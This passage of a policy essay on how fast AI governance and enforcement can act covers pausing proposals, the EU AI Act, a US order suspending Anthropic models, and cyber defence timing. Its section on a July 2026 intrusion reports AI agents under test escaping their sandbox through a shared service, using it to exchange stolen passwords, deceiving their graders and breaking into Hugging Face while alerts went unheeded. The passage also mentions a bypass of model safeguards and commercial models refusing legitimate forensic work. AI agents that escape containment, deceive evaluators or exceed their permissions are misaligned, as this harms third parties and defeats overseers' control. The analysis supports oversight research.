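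An agreement among companies could remove this disadvantage. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that developers stop work when tests reveal dangerous abilities, under either a voluntary scheme or a legal duty. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause in such a case. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together in this way. However, competitors that agree to hold back may break competition law, and Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support.

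That support is doubtful. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei himself rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that US companies lead China by 6 to 12 months, and would protect the lead with export controls on chips. If he is right, the lead allows a delay of weeks or months, but not the year or two he would like unless the controls also slow China down or China agrees to slow down too.

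Attackers will also ignore any limit on how fast an agent may act. Slower development could still help against them, because it delays the tools they can steal or rent and gives defenders time to repair old software. It would delay better defensive tools too, so the benefit depends on how well defenders use the time.

Slowing AI could also harm people who are waiting for its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within a decade. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, also warn against taking a slowdown lightly. They recommend preparations that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. This is a good way to limit the harm from building the option to slow down, but it does not settle when to use that option.

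Others doubt that the companies should control the pace at all. War on the Rocks warns of "performative restraint", in which companies announce voluntary safeguards but remain free to decide what counts as safe. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI company Argil, worries instead about the regulators. He objects that nobody would keep them in check under Amodei's law, and that large companies could use the rules to shut out smaller ones. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but that answers only part of this objection. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and has proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

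### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that regulation of powerful AI would have to cover more companies and countries every year, because systems of a given power keep getting cheaper. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen by a factor of about 10 a year, with a range of 3 to 30.

For example, if an ability costs $1 billion today and its cost falls at the same rate, it will cost $1 million in three years. It will cost $37 million at the slow end of Hanson's range and $37,000 at the fast end. A regulator that starts by watching a handful of companies would soon have to watch thousands. Hanson adds that no clear line separates AI from other software, and that enforcement would in effect require a world government.

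A rule could instead apply only to the most capable systems at any given time, as Amodei proposes. Hanson replies that this does not help if the rule holds those systems back, because more and more developers will then catch up with them. This objection is strong against a permanent limit but weaker against a delay of a few months, which gives fewer developers time to catch up.

Whether a temporary limit would stay temporary depends on what people learn in the meantime. Hanson sees little reason to expect a breakthrough in controlling AI, and notes that people mostly learn to control things by working with them. A reader of his blog answered that haste makes companies careless, and that they could avoid many mistakes by applying what they already know. Events in 2026 support the reader's argument. OpenAI found escape routes within days of pausing to look for them, and addressing Anthropic's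 thousands of security issues did not require a scientific breakthrough either. Amodei's waiting period also partly answers Hanson's second point, because researchers could study the new model during that time. But fixing ordinary security flaws does not show that a few more months would solve the deeper problem of alignment.

### Where limits are enforceable

A limit is easiest to enforce when every action has to pass through a point that someone controls. A company can cap its own agents' spending because it controls the account. A bank can hold a payment because the money cannot leave without the bank's approval. An exchange can delay every order it receives, although traders may take their business elsewhere. NYSE American copied IEX's 350-microsecond delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later. A rule covering all of a country's exchanges would stop traders from avoiding a delay by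 switching between them.

There is no such point for an attacker who runs a model on their own computers. A developer also cannot slow the copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

AI development lies somewhere in between. Only a few companies now work at the frontier, so a government could plausibly supervise all of those in its own country. It would still need to know what happens inside them, and a threshold is useful only if someone can measure whether a model has passed it. Public releases are easier to check than research. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, made a similar distinction when he endorsed Amodei's first essay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. But limiting only releases would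 not have prevented the July attack, because the agents escaped from an internal test.

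## The case for slow lawmaking and fast enforcement

A spending cap can stop an agent at once because someone set the amount beforehand. The third position, slow rules with fast enforcement, generalizes this. A parliament might debate for two years when a bank must hold a suspicious payment, and the bank's software can then hold one in milliseconds.

### Fast parts within slow limits

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, explained in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) how fast and slow processes can share one system. He argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that connections are strong within each part and weak between parts. One of his examples is a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Temperature differences within a room even out in hours, but those between rooms last for days.

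Suppose the temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every 10 minutes, and the difference between two rooms halves every 10 hours. After an hour, the difference between the cubicles has fallen to 1/64 of its original size, while the difference between the rooms has fallen by only 7%. Anyone predicting a cubicle's temperature over the next hour can therefore treat the other rooms as fixed, while a prediction for the whole building over the next week needs only the average temperature of each room.

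Law and enforcement can have the same relationship. The law changes so slowly that a bank's software can treat it as fixed, and legislators need only totals, such as how much money customers lose to fraud. But Simon was describing how systems behave, not recommending a form of government. The division fails if the fast parts affect each other strongly. When thousands of trading programs react to one another, they can change the whole market before anyone revises the limits.

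It also stops working if the limits go out of date too soon. If the right value for a limit changes by a factor g each year, and lawmakers can tolerate an error of a factor m, they have to revise it at least every

T = log m / log g years

Hanson estimates that the cost of a given AI ability falls by a factor of 10 a year. At that rate, a threshold that depends on this cost is wrong by a factor of 2 after 3.6 months. At the slow end of his range, a factor of 3 a year, the same error takes 7.6 months to develop. The EU needed 40 months to turn the proposed AI Act into law, and over that time the threshold would be wrong by a factor of about 2,000 on Hanson's central estimate. A ban on defrauding customers needs no such revision. This difference is a good reason to put goals in statutes and leave numbers to a body that can change them several times a year.

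### Why deliberation takes time

In the United States, an agency that wants to make an ordinary rule has to publish a draft, invite comments, answer the important ones and give reasons for its final choice. People who object can then ask a court to strike the rule down. The whole process often takes years.

Consultation brings out facts that officials lack, such as which hospitals would lose a service they depend on. It also makes people more willing to accept a rule they dislike, because they had a chance to argue against it. Published reasons let critics look for the weakest one, and an appeal can correct a mistake in a particular case. Delay without these procedures provides none of these benefits.

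Companies also need rules that last long enough to plan around. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller counted constancy among the conditions any legal system must meet in *The Morality of Law* (1964). The Korea Times' *AI has no future without credible regulation* (2026) argues that even bad rules are better for the AI industry than unstable ones, because AI companies invest large sums over many years. It predicts less stability in the United States now that the Supreme Court has ruled, in Trump v. Slaughter on 29 June 2026, that the president may dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. The court exempted only the Federal Reserve.

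In *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help*, McIntosh defends slow university committees. A working group that spends 14 months on a student assessment policy is doing its job, he writes, and a committee that met continuously would no longer deliberate. But a committee doesn't know what is happening between its meetings. He proposes that a person or small team monitor AI developments and report to the committee under conditions the committee sets. The committee would have to consider the advice but would be free to reject it. In terms of the timing rule, this would shorten detection and leave judgment as slow as before.

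### The pacing problem

The law professor Gary Marchant popularised the term "pacing problem" in a 2011 book of essays he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He argued that law falls behind technology because lawmakers often write rules as if technology would stand still, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at changing the law.

David Collingridge described the drawback of waiting in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that controlling it is expensive.

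Yet fast technology cannot explain every delay. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) lists older cases. Mark Twain described the damage from hydraulic mining in an 1872 book, but a court did not end the practice until 1884. Doctors had identified black lung in coal miners by the mid-19th century, but federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969. Coal dust did not change in that time. The people who profited from mining had reasons to resist regulation, and faster procedures would not have removed those reasons. For AI, too, it matters whether lawmakers are unable to act in time or unwilling to.

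### The EU AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it was thinking mainly of systems with a particular purpose, such as software that sorts job applications. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. A slow process can therefore take account of new technology if it is still under way when the technology appears.

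Those rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. It can demand information, test a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, it must share its preliminary findings with the developer and hear the reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine. On paper, this is close to what the third position recommends.

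The duties for high-risk systems are weaker evidence for slow lawmaking. They were due to start in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026, five weeks before the first deadline. The EU can therefore change a law in about seven months when enough governments and companies want it to.

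This speed had drawbacks. The Commission made its proposal without a full impact assessment, and job applicants will wait 16 months longer for protection. Companies that had prepared on time spent money earlier than they had to, so they may take the next deadline less seriously.

Enforcement may also be slow. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act divides responsibility between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, and that agents make it harder to tell who should step in. The authorities and the Office also need technical experts whom governments struggle to hire.

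### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners. On Thursday Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

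At 5:21 pm on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model without a licence. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

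The government issued the order about a day after the warning but took 18 days to undo it. Commerce let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic reopened Fable the next day.

The suspension probably didn't prevent much harm. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Amazon had used Fable to find. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The suspension did lead to a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also flags more harmless programming requests.

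S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risk. The government did not publish its reasons at the time, so outsiders could not judge whether it or Anthropic was right.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain export. Such letters are common for sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It applied to allies as well as adversaries. Jimmy Goodrich, who studies technology and conflict at the University of California, called it "not well thought-out" and complained that it even stopped Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research, according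 to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*.

The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied the order to all foreigners. Users receive Fable's answers but not the model itself, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules. The government could reply that a rival can train a similar model on a large number of answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

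Congress had made this speed possible with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export controls from the usual duty to consult and from much of the usual court review. Kessler added that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

Spencer Fane points out that Commerce may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but the exact terms of those commitments are secret. Commerce has set no criteria for a new order and promised no hearing or appeal. Customers who lost the service had no say at any stage.

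Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, while objecting to this as a long-term arrangement. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government early access to their models, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains that the tests for deciding which models the scheme covers are secret. After the suspension, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau could restrict models whose developers stayed outside the scheme. In October, the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* quoted another official as saying that the government would probably use export controls again on a company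 that did not cooperate. Companies facing this threat are not really free to stay out of the scheme.

The suspension was fast enforcement, but it was not based on a rule that lawmakers had taken time to write. Even Anthropic wrote, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

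### The UK Financial Conduct Authority

Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told a conference less than two weeks after the suspension that "legislation will never keep up", according to PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026). He compared AI to "buy now, pay later" credit, which lets shoppers pay in instalments and took about six years to come under the FCA's rules. A review for the FCA called for urgent regulation in February 2021, but the rules did not take effect until 15 July 2026. Deliberation accounts for only part of that delay, since the government changed in that time as well as the Treasury holding several consultations.

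Rathi (2026), in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, proposes relying less on new legislation. He describes a regulator that puts more emphasis on competition, collaboration and risks to the whole system, and speaks of acting before legislation catches up. The FCA can do this because many of its rules prescribe a result instead of a method. Since July 2023, for example, its Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, whatever technology they use. Mills (2026), in *The FCA’s long term review into AI and retail financial services*, defends this approach as more flexible.

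The FCA can apply such a duty to a new AI product on the day it appears. But a firm may not know what the duty requires until the FCA tells it, perhaps after something has gone wrong. In January 2026 a committee of the House of Commons asked the FCA for practical guidance on AI, and the FCA said in June that it would publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year. A regulator that interprets a broad duty also makes choices that Parliament never debated.

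| Case | Problem visible | Action | Time | Cost in accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | November 2022 | Enforcement powers, August 2026 | 3 years 8 months | Low, since developers have a hearing and an appeal |
| EU, high-risk systems | April 2021 or earlier | Duties start December 2027 and August 2028 | At least 6 years 8 months | Postponement without a full impact assessment |
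| US, Anthropic's models | 11 June 2026 | Order, 12 June 2026 | About 1 day | No published reasons, hearing or criteria |
| UK, buy now, pay later | February 2021 or earlier | FCA rules, July 2026 | At least 5 years 5 months | Low, but borrowers lacked protection in the meantime |

These cases differ too much to measure how much accountability is lost for each day saved. They show that some of the long delays were unnecessary for accountability, and that the US government could have given reasons or held a hearing in the 18 days after its order without delaying the order.

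### Attempts to make rules faster

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced an office that would use AI to draft laws and suggest amendments. The government forecast that this would make lawmaking up to 70% faster. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Officials wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

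Faster drafting saves only the time that drafting takes. If it makes up a share s of the whole process and AI makes it k times as fast, the total falls to

1 − s + s/k

of its former length. If drafting takes 6 months of a 30-month process, even instant drafting saves just 20%. For a saving of 70%, drafting and research must have taken at least 70% of the time, or the government must also have shortened the debate. This is more plausible in the UAE, where the federal parliament is advisory, than in the EU, where the AI Act spent 40 months in negotiation after the Commission had published its draft.

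The quality of the drafts is another problem. In 2025 the Washington Post described a US government tool that used AI to identify regulations for repeal. It had gone through more than 1,000 sections of housing regulations in less than two weeks, but an employee of the housing department said it had misread the law several times. If people have to check every such judgment, the tool saves less time.

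Governments can also publish rules as code, so that software can apply a change as soon as it takes effect. New South Wales did this with a regulation on community gaming in 2020. But turning a law into code involves choices about what the law means, even when the law is as precise as a speed limit. In 2013 Lisa Shay and colleagues gave 52 programmers data from a car journey and asked them to write software that would issue speeding tickets. On average, the software issued hundreds of tickets for the journey when programmers were told to follow the letter of the law, and only one or two when they were told to follow its intent.

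Mistakes in such software spread quickly. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt program estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their yearly income, and the government demanded money back when the estimate didn't match what they had reported. The method was unlawful, because an average doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. By the time the government abandoned the method in late 2019, it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people. Fast enforcement therefore needs a way to pause it quickly when many people dispute the results.

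Legislatures can save more time by delegating decisions to experts. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model faces stricter duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can change this threshold without a new law, though Parliament and the member states then have three months to object. This is much faster than legislation, but on Hanson's central estimate, a threshold becomes wrong by a factor of 2 in 3.6 months, which is only slightly longer than the objection period.

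Delegation also requires a capable body. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-run regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because a government agency supervises it and nearly a century of securities law supports it. Governments may also lack the means to check AI companies' claims. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, warned of a "tokenocracy" in which only those with access to computing power can do the necessary research. Johannes Bauer, an economist on the same panel, wants a new version of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until it lost its funding in 1995. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*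 (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses a broader proposal that governments build such capacity now, before they know which AI risks are real.

The AI Act's computing threshold also tightens the rules automatically, since stricter duties begin as soon as a model crosses it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, finds such thresholds appealing because developers can predict and measure computing power before training starts. But a developer can stay just below the threshold, and better methods can make a smaller model equally dangerous. She would use the threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely.

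US banking has a longer record. Since 1991 the law has required supervisors to impose stricter limits on a bank as its capital falls. If capital drops to 2% of assets, they must normally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the scheme had not prevented heavy losses after 2008. One reason was that a bank's reported capital often falls only after the bank is in serious trouble. Even a fast, automatic rule can therefore act too late if it depends on a slow indicator.

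### Harms that nobody foresaw

The main objection to the third position is that rules written in advance miss new kinds of harm. The AI Act, for example, fits agents poorly. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Claude, while running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices, lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A rule against biased or inaccurate outputs would hardly have covered this.

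Broader rules miss fewer cases and go out of date more slowly than precise ones, but they are harder for machines to apply. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained in 1992 that a precise rule takes more effort to write and less to apply, while a broad standard leaves most of the work to whoever applies it. A program can easily block every payment above 500, but to block every unreasonable payment, it has to judge what is reasonable, and people have then handed it part of the deliberation they meant to keep.

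Defenders of the third position can reply that a legislature may grant emergency powers for unforeseen harm, provided that each use expires and somebody reviews it. A short time limit also lets officials act on weaker evidence. Suppose that suspending a model costs its users c a day for t days and prevents a harm H that would otherwise happen with probability p. The suspension is worthwhile if

p > c × t / H

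If a suspension costs 10 million a day and the possible harm is 2 billion, the probability of harm must exceed 9% to justify an 18-day suspension, but only 1.5% to justify a three-day one. This assumes that three days are enough to find out whether the danger is real, so the government needs testers who can start at once.

The FCA already has a power of this kind. It can restrict a financial product without consulting anyone, but only for up to 12 months. In November 2019 it announced a ban on marketing risky "mini-bonds" to ordinary investors, which took effect on 1 January 2020. It consulted while the ban was in force and made it permanent when the temporary one ran out. The FCA could act within weeks once it decided to, but by then more than 11,000 people who had bought such bonds from London Capital & Finance had already lost their money. The company had collapsed in January 2019.

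An expiry date can also become a formality. In 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration issued a temporary ban on a whole class of drugs related to fentanyl, which was due to expire after two years. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2025. Legislators voted each time, unlike with the order against Anthropic, but the temporary measure had by then lasted seven years.

De Mooy's proposals for reviewing AI models before release address this problem. She wants a time limit on each review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its grounds. The developer would receive written reasons and could appeal to another authority. If the reviewers repeatedly failed to report on their work, their power would lapse or return to Congress for renewal. Most of these safeguards take effect after the initial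 decision, so they would not have delayed an order like the one in June.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). A statute would give this emergency power a firmer legal footing than a private letter about exports. But the department could use it only after a catastrophe, so at best it could prevent the next one.

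## Cyberattacks: where defenders lose time

Most security teams already combine slow rules with fast enforcement, but attackers still get through. Whether a faster defence would stop them depends on which step takes too long.

An intrusion usually has three stages. The attacker gets in, for example with a stolen password or through a software flaw, then spreads to other computers, and finally steals data or disables systems. The defence has four steps. A monitoring program raises an alert, someone decides whether it is real (triage), the team contains the attacker, and the team then repairs whatever let the attacker in. In the timing rule, alert and triage make up the detection time, and containment is the reaction time. Repair usually comes too late to stop the current attack, but it can keep the next attacker from getting in the same way.

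### How fast attackers move

The most quoted figure is breakout time, which CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, defines as the time between an intruder's first access and the move onto another system. For criminal intrusions it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives averages of 98 minutes in 2021 and 48 in 2024. It also mentions a case in which data theft began within four minutes of entry.

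CrowdStrike used to recommend that companies detect an intruder within 1 minute, investigate within 10 and contain the attack within 60. That was a sensible target when the average intruder needed 98 minutes to spread. The average is now 29 minutes, so a team that takes the full hour is too late to stop the spread.

The average leaves out the attacks that defenders stopped earliest, because an intruder who never leaves the first computer has no breakout time. It also doesn't show how much the cases differ. The average is 29 minutes if nine intruders take 32 minutes and one takes 2, but also if five take 5 minutes and five take 53. A team that responds within 20 minutes of entry would stop nine intruders in the first group but only five in the second.

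Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, measures how long intruders stay in a network before the victim finds out. In its 2026 report the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The figure comes from cases Mandiant investigated, so it may not represent attacks in general. In the cases where one criminal group broke in and passed the access to another, the handoff typically took more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. A minor alert that a team would once have left until the next morning may now mean that a more dangerous group is already inside.

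A third measure is the time between the release of a patch (a software update that fixes a flaw) and the first known attack on that flaw. Mandiant's average was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, and 5 days in 2023. In its 2026 report the average is about minus 7, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. Patches can still help when the average is negative. If attackers exploit four flaws 40 days before the patch and six flaws 15 days after it, the average is minus 7, but a company that patches within two weeks is in time for six of the ten.

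| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Value for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time (CrowdStrike) | First access | Move to another system | 29 minutes (average) |
| Hand-off time (Mandiant) | First group gets in | Second group takes over | 22 seconds (median) |
| Dwell time (Mandiant) | First access | Victim learns of the intruder | 14 days (median) |
| Time to exploit (Mandiant) | Release of the patch | First known attack | −7 days (average) |

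CrowdStrike sells software that detects and isolates intruders, and Mandiant sells investigations, so both gain when customers worry about speed. Their figures may still be accurate, but they choose which ones to put first. CrowdStrike describes the fall from 48 minutes to 29 as a 65% increase in speed, which sounds larger than a 40% cut in time, although both are correct. A company can also learn little from the 27-second record about the attack it is likely to face.

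From these figures, detection appears to be the slowest step in an attack. An intruder can spread within half an hour, but the typical victim in Mandiant's sample took two weeks to notice.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack is unusually well documented because both Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, published detailed accounts. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI model must find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The set included 198 tasks that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents looked elsewhere for the answers and concluded that Hugging Face might have them.

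They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they all used the same internal service to install software, and they used it as a message board to share tools and stolen passwords. They also reached the internet through a flaw in that service. From there they took over a computing environment that a customer of another company had left exposed, and used it as a base.

The 17,600 agent actions that Hugging Face recovered were spread unevenly across the days of the intrusion, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The agents took 4,914 actions on 9 and 10 July and spent most of those two days on preparation. On Saturday 11 July they took 7,677, or one every 11 seconds on average.

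| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the first break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | First recovered action | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents read internal data from a Hugging Face server | 0 |
| 11 July, 16:07 | They run their first command on a server | 11 h 29 min |
| 11 July, 19:53 | They fully control one machine | 15 h 15 min |
| 11 July, 22:43 | They have administrator access to several groups of servers | 18 h 5 min |
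| 13 July, 00:50 | They download private source code | 44 h 12 min |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action, after Hugging Face cuts their access | 57 h 36 min |

The agents eventually ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private collections of source code. They also took passwords and keys for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system. But they opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

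These agents spread more slowly than the average criminal in CrowdStrike's data. Even counting from their first command, they took almost two hours to run commands on several servers and almost four to take full control of one machine. A team that reacted within 45 minutes of a clear alarm could have stopped them on Saturday afternoon. Their advantage was the number of things they could try. Hugging Face, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that such agents can test more ways in, replace failed ones faster and leave more evidence for defenders to interpret.

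### Alerts that nobody acted on

According to noze, several of Hugging Face's monitoring systems picked up signs of the attack while it was under way, but the company did not treat the alerts urgently enough or connect them in time. The training organisation SANS says the early signs were weak and each fell below the threshold for escalation.

Combining weak warning signs can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, and in any given hour a healthy computer has a 1% chance of showing each of three signs. Investigating every sign would mean 7,200 false alarms a day. If a program raises an alarm only when all three appear on the same computer in the same hour, and the signs are independent, it will raise a false alarm about once every four days. In practice, a routine software update might cause all three at once. An attacker could also avoid the alarm by spreading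 the work over many computers, as OpenAI's agents did with their short-lived environments.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the same system more favourably, crediting a language model that sorts security alerts with connecting the signs and discovering the attack. Both accounts can be true if the model made the connection but nobody received an urgent call. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests they did not always do so before.

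Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* describes the main problem as too little visibility into what agents do. That may be true of agents in general, but in this case both companies had evidence in their records and did not recognise its importance.

OpenAI had even more warning. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. They traced it to the ExploitGym test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the software service, investigators found that the agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and closed the flaws it knew about. The new version went online early on 6 July and tests resumed on 7 July. By just after midnight on 8 July, agents were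 on the internet again through a different flaw.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, staff had the information but misjudged it, so a faster alarm would not have changed the decision made that day.

Defenders were slow to react on 19 July, when agents in a later test broke into OpenAI's own systems. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 the agents had read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool itself. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

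All three of OpenAI's alerts came on a weekend, as did the worst day of the attack on Hugging Face. This could be a coincidence. But agents work at the same pace all week, so a defence that depends on office hours is slowest to respond to an attack that starts on Friday evening.

OpenAI has since reversed its default, and staff should now pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert from its new monitors is false. It is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers an alert. The 30-minute rule would have stopped the 19 July tests at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the passwords. It keeps an attack from continuing while staff investigate, so they don't have to understand it any faster.

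### Whether better monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The system uses AI to check other models' written reasoning and actions for signs of deception or attempts to get around security. OpenAI had such monitoring before July, but used it mainly for agents that write code inside the company and much less for research tests.

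The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about trying to deceive the programs that graded them, and they had been on the internet for three days before the break-in. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also ran a different monitor, which reviews risky actions, on records of the attack. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested.

But it is still OpenAI's own estimate of what would have happened. The company doesn't say what activity would have triggered the page or give a false alarm rate. It also built the current system after learning what this attack looked like, so the attack is an easy test. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research doesn't verify the estimate, because it did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes.

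A page also would not have stopped the agents by itself. The staff who received the alert on 27 June let the test continue, and they might have done the same on 9 or 10 July. An extra day helps only with something like the new 30-minute rule in place.

OpenAI also found out too late to help the victim. The first alert that OpenAI links to its discovery came six days after the agents' last action at Hugging Face. By then someone had alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report in Republic World, *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*.

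### AI on the defenders' side

After the attack, Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had done, which passwords they had seen and which of their traces were misleading. A person spending 30 seconds on each of the 17,600 actions would need 147 hours, or more than 18 working days, to read them all once. Hugging Face had AI agents analyse the log instead, and says they finished in hours what would usually take days.

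The logs were hard to analyze because the agents had split up and encrypted much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys that the team could identify after working out the encryption. SANS adds that the record was full of the agents' monologues and test code that looked like malicious software.

Hugging Face says this analysis let it match the attacker's speed, but that is true only of the investigation. The team recovered some of the agents' logs while it was already working to stop the agents, so it could not have analysed the full record in time to prevent the break-in. The analysis helped the team assess and repair the damage. A company that knows sooner which passwords an intruder has seen can replace those first.

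Hugging Face's team first tried leading commercial models. They refused because the team had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's, and noze names Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords inside the company.

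Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test such a model before they need it. The company hosts downloadable models, so it has an interest in this advice, but the advice is sound. AI companies could also approve security teams in advance and give them models with fewer restrictions. Approval takes time because the AI company has to check who is asking, and a team under attack cannot wait for that.

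### Barriers that buy time

Network segmentation, which divides a network into parts and allows only necessary connections between them, lengthens the protection time. If an intruder needs b minutes to get through each of n barriers, the defence holds when

n × b > D + R

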